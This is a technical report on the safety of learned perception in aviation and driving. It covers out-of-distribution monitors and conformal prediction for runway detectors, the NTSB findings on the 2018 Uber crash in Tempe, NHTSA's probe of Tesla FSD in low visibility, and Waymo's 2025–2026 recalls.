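In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test pictures with fog, blur, noise and extra brightness at three levels of severity. Some of the OOD monitor's results are below, again as percentages of all pictures in each row.

| Pictures | Detector wrong | Rejected by the OOD monitor | Rejected although the detector was right |
|---|---|---|---|
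| Unaltered | 20.2 | 19.1 | 15.0 |
| Light fog | 24.2 | 40.0 | 31.1 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 94.7 | 66.6 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 99.8 | 67.9 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 |

Heavy fog made the images look very unusual, but the detector was still right about 71% of them. Medium frosted blur caused more errors, yet the monitor rejected those images almost as often as unaltered ones. The monitor measures how unusual an image is in four respects, but the detector's errors also depend on other things.

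Rejecting nearly all pictures in heavy fog may be the right policy, because the operational design domain excludes fog and the developer has no evidence that the detector works in it. Dario and colleagues argue that such pictures are rare enough to make a high rejection rate acceptable. Their argument does not address frosted blur, where the monitor missed 32.7 of the 38.6 percentage points of error.

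Out-of-model-scope monitors aim to predict a network's errors directly, but the one from Dario and colleagues did badly on altered images. Under heavy noise, the error rate was 81.6%, of which the monitor caught only 4.7 percentage points. The researchers suggest that noise disturbs the network's internal values, which the monitor depends on.

Every detector of this kind needs a threshold, and no threshold works well for pictures that are only slightly unfamiliar. Suppose the scores of familiar pictures follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 1.64 rejects 5% of them. If unfamiliar pictures have the same spread and a mean of 4, the detector catches 99% of them. It catches 64% if their mean is 2 and only 13% if it is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0 would catch 69% of the last group but also reject half of the familiar pictures. Valentin (2022)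 likewise notes in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap significantly in simple methods.

Most alarms are false when unfamiliar images are rare. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those and falsely rejects 5% of the rest, then 100,000 images produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. About 98% of the alarms that pilots or software would have to respond to would be false.

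It is not always clear which images should count as unfamiliar. Valentin considers a network whose training pictures include each of two features but never both together. For example, they might show wet runways by day and dry runways at night, but no wet runway at night. If the network handles this new combination well, rejecting the picture makes the system less available without preventing an error. But a monitor that checks wetness and darkness separately will accept the picture even if the network handles it badly.

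Unusual behaviour is an equally imperfect sign of danger. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, simulated more than 5,000 drone flights around obstacles and looked for erratic steering. Between 50% and 74% of erratic decisions led to unsafe states, depending on the dataset, and 11% to 36% of unsafe states occurred without significant signs of erratic steering. The obstacle-avoidance software was not a neural network, so the weak relationship between erratic steering and danger is not limited to learned components.

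### Does the network use the runway to find the runway?

In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues proposed checking whether a network's internal features support its estimate. They trained a vision transformer to locate runway corners. It divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid of squares and represents each square with a list of 384 numbers.

They then used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, in these lists. Each list can be approximately reproduced by combining at most eight atoms. Some atoms respond to runway edges or markings, and others to the colours or textures of pictures from a particular source.

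The pictures in LARDv2 come from a flight simulator and three sources of satellite imagery, which let Valentin and colleagues separate "contentful" atoms from "stylistic" ones automatically. They measured how often each atom was active in each source, then labelled the half with the most even activity contentful and the other half stylistic. By their measure, about 82% of the network's reliance was on contentful atoms.

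That figure is weak evidence of good performance. A second network, which started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, relied on contentful atoms to almost the same degree (80%), but its median error on test pictures was 3.19 pixels, compared with 1.91 for the pretrained network. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot explain this difference.

A monitor built for use in flight checks which atoms are active in the parts of the picture that the network relies on. It treats the picture as unsuitable by default, and each active atom on its list can only raise the suitability score. A version with 34 atoms reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen suitable picture higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one 96% of the time.

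The test was easy, however. The unsuitable pictures were crops that contained none of the four runway corners, so the monitor only had to detect whether a runway was present. The experiment did not test whether the monitor can detect a more dangerous error, in which the runway is visible but the network misplaces its corners.

The labels also depend on how the four sources differ. If all four show clear skies, the method could label an atom that responds to clear skies as contentful. The proposal's main advantage over an ordinary OOD score is that it can identify which expected features are missing, and an engineer can look at the pictures that activate those features.

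### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of protection. It adds a margin to a network's output so that the resulting range contains the true value with a chosen probability. If X is the input, Y the true value and C(X) the range, the guarantee is

P(Y in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted rate of failure. For 90% coverage, α is 0.1.

Suppose engineers want an error margin for TaxiNet's estimates of cross-track error. They run the network on 99 labelled pictures that were not in its training set and sort the errors in its estimates from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 1.2 metres, they attach a margin of plus or minus 1.2 metres to every new estimate.

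The proof ranks the new picture's error among the errors of the 99. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and so no larger than 1.2 metres. This argument holds however the network works, although a poor network gets a wide margin.

The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the old and new pictures would not change their joint probabilities. Pictures from one landing approach violate this condition because they share the same runway, light and weather. If the first one is foggy, the next thousand probably are too. Dario and colleagues kept all pictures of any given runway in the same part of their data for a similar reason.

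Guaranteeing a very small failure rate also requires a very large calibration set. With n calibration pictures, the method can give a finite margin only if α is at least 1/(n + 1). Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even if a failure rate per picture were comparable with a rate per hour, an α of one in a billion would require about a billion labelled pictures.

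Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to runway boxes, using two detectors adapted to aerial pictures. For each calibration picture, they measured how far each side of the true box lay outside the predicted one. They then moved each side of new boxes outwards by a margin based on these errors. Since any of the four sides can fail, they divided the allowed error rate, α, by four, so a target of 90% coverage for the whole box means a target of 97.5% for each side.

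A fixed margin fits nearby runways more closely than distant ones. If a box that fits a runway exactly measures 100 by 40 pixels, adding 5 pixels to each side enlarges it to 110 by 50, and the original box fills 73% of the enlarged one. For a distant runway whose box measures 20 by 8 pixels, the enlarged box is 30 by 18, and the original fills only 30% of it. Zouzou and colleagues therefore also tested margins proportional to the size of the box. They introduced a measure, conformal mean average precision, that counts a box as correct only if it contains the whole runway and still fits closely.

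Researchers have concluded that conformal prediction can make runway detection more reliable. But their method calculates margins from cases in which the detector found the runway, so the guarantee does not cover runways that it missed. If a detector finds 95% of runways, and the detected box plus its margin contains the full runway in 90% of those cases, the system captures the full runway in only 85.5% of pictures.

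### How 90% coverage can hide failure in fog

The guarantee is an average over all pictures, and it can hold while the method fails almost completely in one condition. Suppose that 95% of pictures are clear and 5% are foggy, and that the margin covers the true value in 94.5% of clear pictures and 4.5% of foggy ones. The overall coverage is

0.95 × 0.945 + 0.05 × 0.045 = 0.90.

In a test of 20,000 pictures, the margin would contain the right answer for 17,955 of the 19,000 clear pictures and 45 of the 1,000 foggy ones. That is 18,000 in total, or 90%, so the guarantee would hold. But an aircraft approaching in fog would have the right answer inside its margin in fewer than one picture in twenty.

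This failure occurs even though the calibration set contains fog in the right proportion, so there is no distribution shift. If fog becomes more common, the overall guarantee fails too. With fog in half the pictures, coverage would fall to 49.5%.

Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition. Calibrating on foggy pictures would produce a much wider margin, with 90% coverage in fog. This requires enough labelled pictures of fog and a reliable way to detect fog in flight, so engineers would again have to choose a threshold. Separate calibration also helps only with conditions that engineers have thought to separate.

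Another method gives more weight to calibration pictures of kinds that are more common in service than in the calibration set. If fog makes up 5% of the calibration set and 50% of actual approaches, each foggy picture counts ten times and each clear one about half. This restores the overall guarantee if the weights are right and nothing else has changed, but it does not guarantee 90% in fog. The method cannot account for kinds of pictures that are absent from the calibration set, because there are none to reweight.

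Robust versions of conformal prediction instead widen the margin to allow for any change in the picture up to a stated size. Zouzou and colleagues point to work that does this efficiently by using networks with a known limit L on their slope. If a picture can move by a distance of at most r, the error can grow by at most L × r, so engineers add that amount to the margin. Even with a low L of 0.1 pixels per unit of distance, allowing for a scene that is a tenth brighter (a distance of about 39) would add 3.9 pixels to each side of a runway that may be less than ten pixels wide.

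## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a pedestrian outside the expected categories

A runway detector passes its box to further software, so an error in the box becomes an error in the aircraft's calculated position. Self-driving cars have a longer chain, in which software detects and classifies objects, predicts where each one will go, and plans the car's path around them. On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact.

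The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the crash happened inside the operational design domain. Uber allowed the vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, to drive itself on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather. The road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Herzberg was crossing away from any crosswalk, which broke Arizona law, but Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing this.

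### From first detection to impact

The system first detected Herzberg when the SUV was about 107 metres away. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and it never labelled her a pedestrian. The first label below came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
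| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
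| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's lane |

The SUV was slowing slightly for a planned right turn, not for Herzberg. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency for the first time. An alarm sounded at 0.2 seconds. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

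### How a changing label became a wrong prediction

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

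At the crash site, the SUV's lane began about 10.2 metres from the kerb of the central median. Suppose a person is 6.0 metres from that kerb and, half a second later, 6.8 metres from it. The person is moving at 1.6 metres per second and in three more seconds will be 11.6 metres from the kerb, in front of the SUV. If the software changes the person's label between the two measurements, it keeps only the second position. It can't calculate a velocity from one position, so it predicts that the person will stay at 6.8 metres, in the next lane and out of the SUV's path.

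Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label matched the previous one, so the software had some history to use. It still predicted travel along the left lane, the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle there.

The software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict from measured velocity that such a person would cross, but only while it kept detecting the person and labelling them as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes both the wrong labels and the wrong predictions to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalking. The link to the predictions is clear, but the labels are harder to explain this way, because the same report describes a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would be pointless if the system could never label them as pedestrians.

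### The delay before emergency braking

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber said it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

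If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded the alarm and began to slow the vehicle gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

The recorded speeds give a rough idea of how much each rule mattered. At 1.2 seconds, the SUV was about 22 metres from Herzberg. The brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared at the permitted rate of increase, so removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. At 2.5 seconds, the SUV was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit. A correct prediction at that point would have made emergency braking unnecessary.

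### The classifier and the written rules

The NTSB does not identify which parts of the system were neural networks. The classifier is the most likely candidate, because engineers cannot write a complete set of rules for recognising a pedestrian. Its labels for a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night may have been undefined behaviour, but the published record does not describe the training data. The record also gives the labels without the scores behind them, so the classifier could have been unsure throughout or confident in each successive mistake.

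The other failures appear to have come from decisions that engineers wrote into the design:

- Discard an object's earlier positions when its label changes.
- Treat an "other" object as stationary.
- Give a pedestrian away from a crosswalk no goal of crossing.
- Wait one second before braking in an emergency.
- Do not brake hard unless it will prevent the crash.

A reviewer could have found the danger in these rules without analysing any network, by asking how the system would treat a moving object whose label kept changing. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, a contributor who signs as PBL argued that a process for identifying hazards would surely have exposed the unsuitable categories. Uber's own training supports this view, since the company used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, which shows that it knew about the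 hazard and relied on the operator to handle it.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

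The report also lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators, and its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The group had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators. About five months before the crash, the group had cut the operators in each vehicle from two to one. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

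Uber had also removed a safeguard that did not depend on its own software. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But a British closed-course test also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

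Later research such as *PnPNet* (Liang, 2020) concerns the software, but the ranking of the human causes is also disputed. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the NTSB recognised that vigilance inevitably declines after 72 routine trips, yet named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. The objection has merit, because the NTSB concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and Uber's design relied on one person to do so. Even so, the operator seriously breached the company's rules by streaming a programme, and an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death.

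### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let deceleration build up four times as fast. With that faster build-up and the original deceleration limit of 7 metres per second squared, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

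The company also kept Volvo's emergency braking active, after changing the frequency of its own radars. It put two people in each vehicle again, added a camera system that alerted a driver who looked away, and created a safety department. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that before the crash, Uber had planned some technical and operational changes.

Uber replayed the sensor data through software from September 2018. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than four seconds left, which would have prevented the crash. The replay is good evidence that Uber had fixed this failure, but weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual road users, because the engineers already knew this case. It also cannot show which change made the difference, because the new software included all of them.

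### Passing uncertainty to the next module

Uber's 2018 software is now history, but the way it handed information from one module to the next was common. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, explain that perception software typically passes on only the most likely class, even when it has calculated a probability for each. A forecaster that receives all the probabilities can combine them:

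P(cross) = Σ P(k) × P(cross | k), with the sum running over all classes k.

Suppose a classifier gives 41% for vehicle, 39% for bicycle and 20% for pedestrian, and the chances that each will cross the road are 1%, 10% and 60%. A forecaster that uses only the top label puts the chance of crossing at 1%. Weighting each chance by the probability of its label and adding the results gives 16.3%, high enough to justify slowing down. If the next scan swaps the top two percentages, the top-label estimate jumps to 10%, while the weighted sum rises only to 16.5%. But the weighted sum depends on which possibilities the engineers include. If they assume that pedestrians never cross there, it falls to 4.3%.

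A planner should also allow for uncertainty about an object's velocity. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) notes that most forecasters used the most likely value of an object's state and ignored the variance, which measures how uncertain that value is. Uber's software treated an unknown velocity as zero, an extreme version of this error. If an unidentified object might be moving at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, after three seconds it could be anywhere within 6 metres of where it started.

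Ivanovic and colleagues built a forecaster, HAICU, that takes the full list of class probabilities along with each object's position and motion. They collected 1,637 scenes from Tokyo and used 70% for training and 15% for testing. HAICU's predicted positions three seconds ahead were off by 1.35 metres on average, compared with 1.41 metres for a version that received only the most likely class. The average gain is small, but for one vehicle whose class was very uncertain, the full probabilities reduced the final error by 3.9 metres.

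The benefit disappeared on data from the ride-hailing company Lyft, where the errors were 0.94 and 0.95 metres. Ivanovic and colleagues found that 2.1% of the objects in that data changed class while under observation, yet the classifier nearly always gave one class a probability close to 100%. Passing on probabilities cannot help if they are overconfident. Taking a majority vote of the labels over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of the changes, because most wrong labels lasted longer.

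Engineers can also avoid passing labels to the forecaster at all. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes systems that pass a network's internal features directly to the forecaster, and others that bypass separate steps such as tracking. Uber's researchers were working on such designs around the time of the crash. Luo, Yang and Urtasun's *Fast and Furious* (2018) presented a single network that detects objects, tracks them and forecasts their motion together. Such designs must still preserve information about the past, and Liang restored tracking for that reason.

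*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes judging uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the plan. By this test, determining whether Herzberg was crossing mattered far more than choosing between the labels "vehicle" and "bicycle", if both labels led to a predicted path along the next lane.

There is encouraging but indirect evidence that better forecasts of uncertainty improve driving. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) connected HAICU and an older forecaster, Trajectron++, to the same planner in a simulator where other vehicles react. When planning eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++ on a scale that combines several aspects of driving. However, the simulator supplied no class probabilities, so HAICU could not use its main advantage. Its forecasts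 were also too cautious, and in a separate test, reducing the predicted variance to a third raised the score from 0.73 to 0.77.

A third forecaster in the same comparison assumed that every object would keep its current velocity, and scored 0.72. This kind of forecast needs an object's recent positions but not its label. If Uber's software had kept Herzberg's positions and run this calculation alongside its label-based predictions, it would probably have predicted, while there was still time to stop, that she would be in the SUV's lane.

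## Tesla's low-visibility crashes: a system that did not detect its own degraded vision

In Tempe, the sensors had a clear view of Elaine Herzberg, but the software misjudged what they had detected. Sun glare, fog or dust can cause a problem earlier, by leaving too little information in the camera image for any software to use. A car with a supervising driver can still be safe then if it detects the problem and alerts the driver in time. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether Tesla's cars do this.

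The investigation covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla now sells as FSD (Supervised). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It chooses a path and follows it, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

### From cameras and radar to cameras alone

Tesla's cars used to have a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. In mid-2021 the company began to rely on cameras alone for driving, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation (PE24031), says Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" as part of this change. Tesla sent the system to new and existing cars as a software update.

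The system is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and to warn the driver. Bad weather does not always cause this problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, notes that wipers can clear rain, headlights can overcome darkness, and a camera can adjust its exposure to bright light. The investigation concerns conditions that the car cannot correct in these ways. Like the out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors for landing aircraft, the system should raise an alarm when a network leaves its well-defined region.

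NHTSA does not publish how the detector works. In 2025, Tesla asked for an entire response to be kept confidential, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version exists. In its letter to Tesla, however, NHTSA names two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks about their training data and classification thresholds. These questions suggest that at least part of the detector is a learned component that classifies camera images.

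### What NHTSA found

NHTSA began its investigation with four crashes and had identified nine by March 2026. The crashes killed a pedestrian and injured another person. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the system did not detect the impaired view or warned the driver too late. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

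Tesla began working on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In the document that opened the second stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA extends its concern to the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated".

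The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. A search for low-visibility crashes is especially likely to miss some if it relies on the car's own records, because a detector that failed to detect fog would not have recorded any. In its letter, NHTSA avoids this problem by also counting crashes where a later assessment or a customer's complaint points to poor visibility.

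### How early a warning has to come

Fog and dust often thicken gradually. Suppose the greatest distance at which the cameras can pick out a car falls from 1,000 metres to 100 metres in one minute. At 30 images a second, that distance shrinks by about 0.13% from one image to the next, so comparing successive images would reveal almost nothing. The detector instead needs a fixed standard for adequate visibility, and engineers have to decide how poor the view must be before it alerts the driver.

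The right threshold depends on how far the car travels before it can stop. In the table's scenario, a car is travelling at 65 mph towards a stopped vehicle, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to the alert and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Distance to the stopped vehicle at the alert | Time to reach it without braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 104 metres or more | 3.6 seconds or more | No impact |
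| 100 metres | 3.4 seconds | 17 mph |
| 75 metres | 2.6 seconds | 45 mph |
| 50 metres | 1.7 seconds | 61 mph |
| 25 metres | 0.9 seconds | 65 mph |

An alert that comes when the cameras can see only 50 metres is correct but almost useless at this speed. A test that only checked whether the detector recognised fog would count that alert as a success. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla how long the detector takes to recognise each condition, how soon an alert follows, and how much time then passes before FSD disengages. It has also asked which conditions the detector cannot recognise.

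An early threshold produces more false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, so a driver who was not looking at the screen could miss it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety. It has also asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking made the system miss more real cases of poor visibility.

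### When the driving software and its check fail together

FSD observes the road only through cameras. If the detector also judges visibility from the camera images, as its name suggests, anything that degrades those images affects both the driving and the detector.

Thick dust can hide a pale van by scattering sunlight into the camera and reducing contrast until the van's pixels match the haze around it. The image is then practically identical to one of an empty road in the same dust, so no software can determine from it whether the van is there. The driving network's confidence does not help, because it can stay high even when a corrupted image makes the network inaccurate.

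The detector's task is easier than the driving software's, because it only has to recognise the dust, not the van. A large patch of white pixels can reveal glare, and missing detail in the distance can reveal fog. The two systems can therefore share cameras without always failing together. A joint failure is more likely when the haze resembles something harmless, such as a pale sky, or when neither network was trained on enough examples of such haze. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the detector's datasets contain.

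The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(driving fails) × P(check fails | driving fails).

Suppose the driving software misses a vehicle ahead in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the detector misses 1% of all cases of poor visibility. If the two failures were independent, they would coincide once in a million encounters. But if the detector misses half of the cases in which the driving software fails, they coincide once in 20,000, which is 50 times as often. The 1% figure could be accurate in both situations. A safety case therefore needs the detector's miss rate when the driving software fails, which cannot be calculated from its average over all cases of poor visibility.

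In the additional crashes in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of or never detected a vehicle ahead, and the warning was also late or missing, so the two failures can occur together. These crashes do not show how often that happens, because when the detector warned a driver in time and the driver braked, there was probably no crash to report.

### What radar could add

Automotive radar typically uses radio waves about 4 millimetres long. Fog droplets and dust grains are much smaller and barely weaken the signal, and sunlight does not dazzle radar. Radar also directly measures how fast the distance to an object is changing. If the radar detects a solid object 80 metres ahead while the cameras show an empty lane, the disagreement is a warning even if the car does not recognise the dust. Cofer's taxiing system used GPS in a similar way.

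Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that adding radar makes the system worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he wrote that cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". Older radars measure direction poorly and can mistake a metal sign above the road for a stopped vehicle. A car that acts on such readings will sometimes brake for nothing, but if it always follows the cameras instead, the radar doesn't help in fog. Uber faced a similar conflict between its own system and Volvo's emergency braking.

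Musk's argument is about safety across all driving, so it could be correct even if cameras alone were more dangerous in dust, because most driving takes place in clear air. The argument is also weaker against a radar that only alerts the driver, since a false alert is much less dangerous than sudden braking. Musk conceded in the same messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's decision, replies that high-resolution radars are now widely available.

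The nine crashes do not show whether removing radar made Teslas more likely to crash in poor visibility. Nobody has published a comparison of how often Teslas with and without active radar crash in fog, glare or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests it ran in poor visibility before and after the change.

NHTSA has also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to design changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title because the document is not public.

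### Photon counting and the supervising driver

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. Tesla has not published a technical description, but the name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a picture processed for human eyes. This could help because a sensor that distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness may preserve differences that disappear in a picture with 256.

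Raw readings would still lack detail where sunlight drives part of the sensor to its maximum, because the readings there are all the same. They also cannot restore light that dust or fog has blocked, so eliminating glare would not solve the other visibility problems under investigation. Changing the images could also affect the detector, and NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted the detector's thresholds when it introduced photon counting, which cars have the feature, and whether it would have helped in each crash.

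Tesla also argues that the driver is responsible. The company has told regulators and courts that whoever is behind the wheel must be ready to intervene at all times, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which covers a separate FSD investigation. This argument has some merit, because a driver who is watching the road can see fog or glare without an alert and take over before the cameras fail.

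But the driver cannot see the cameras' images. Glare that only annoys a person may blind a camera mounted at a different angle. A smooth drive through light haze does not show the driver how much thicker the haze can get before FSD stops detecting the vehicle ahead. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening. Automation complacency is a further risk, as it was in the Uber crash.

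Tesla's publicity may have made supervision harder. NHTSA has asked the company to account for 15 public statements, including a post by Tesla that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla must say whether each statement implies that FSD is more capable than it is.

Some of Tesla's newest vehicles have no driver who can take over. On 3 September 2026, the company began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). EA26002 does not cover them. If a Cybercab's cameras lose their view, alerting the passenger would not help, so the vehicle has to slow down or stop by itself.

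### The investigation in December 2026

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed PE24031 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, and adds six more recent incidents that may be related. The upgrade could provide a basis for NHTSA to seek a recall, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). An open investigation does not establish that the cars have a defect, and NHTSA may still close it without a recall.

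Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 sets of questions, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash.

The investigation appears to have remained open in early December, but the best evidence for this is weak. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese motoring article, described the investigation as continuing on 5 December and mentioned no recall. The article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information.

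The same article says that version 15 of FSD, released in November, improved how the car controls its speed in bad weather. Halving the speed from 65 mph would cut the driver's stopping distance in the earlier example from 104 metres to 37. But the software can slow the car for fog only if it recognises the fog, and NHTSA is investigating that ability.

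## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: closed lanes, flooded roads and school buses

A Tesla driver may notice fog or glare that the software misses. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs robotaxis with nobody behind the wheel, so its software must respond to each situation, sometimes with help from remote staff. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls after its cars mishandled school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police signals.

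A recall in the United States is a formal notice in which a manufacturer tells NHTSA about a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all the cars it recalled. It either changed their software or restricted where and when they could drive, which narrows the operational design domain (ODD). The two remedies act on different parts of the same product:

failures per month = encounters with the hazard per month × P(failure | encounter).

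Suppose the fleet meets 200 closed lanes a month and enters 4% of them, or eight. New software that lowers the rate to 1% would reduce this to two. Keeping cars with the old software away from three-quarters of the closures would also reduce it to two.

| Recall | Reported | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | Set off again before a school bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm | 3,067 | New software |
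| 26E026 | May 2026 | Slowed for flooded lanes on faster roads but did not stop | 3,791 | Narrower ODD, with a final remedy to follow |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones and drove through them at speed | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then new software |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |
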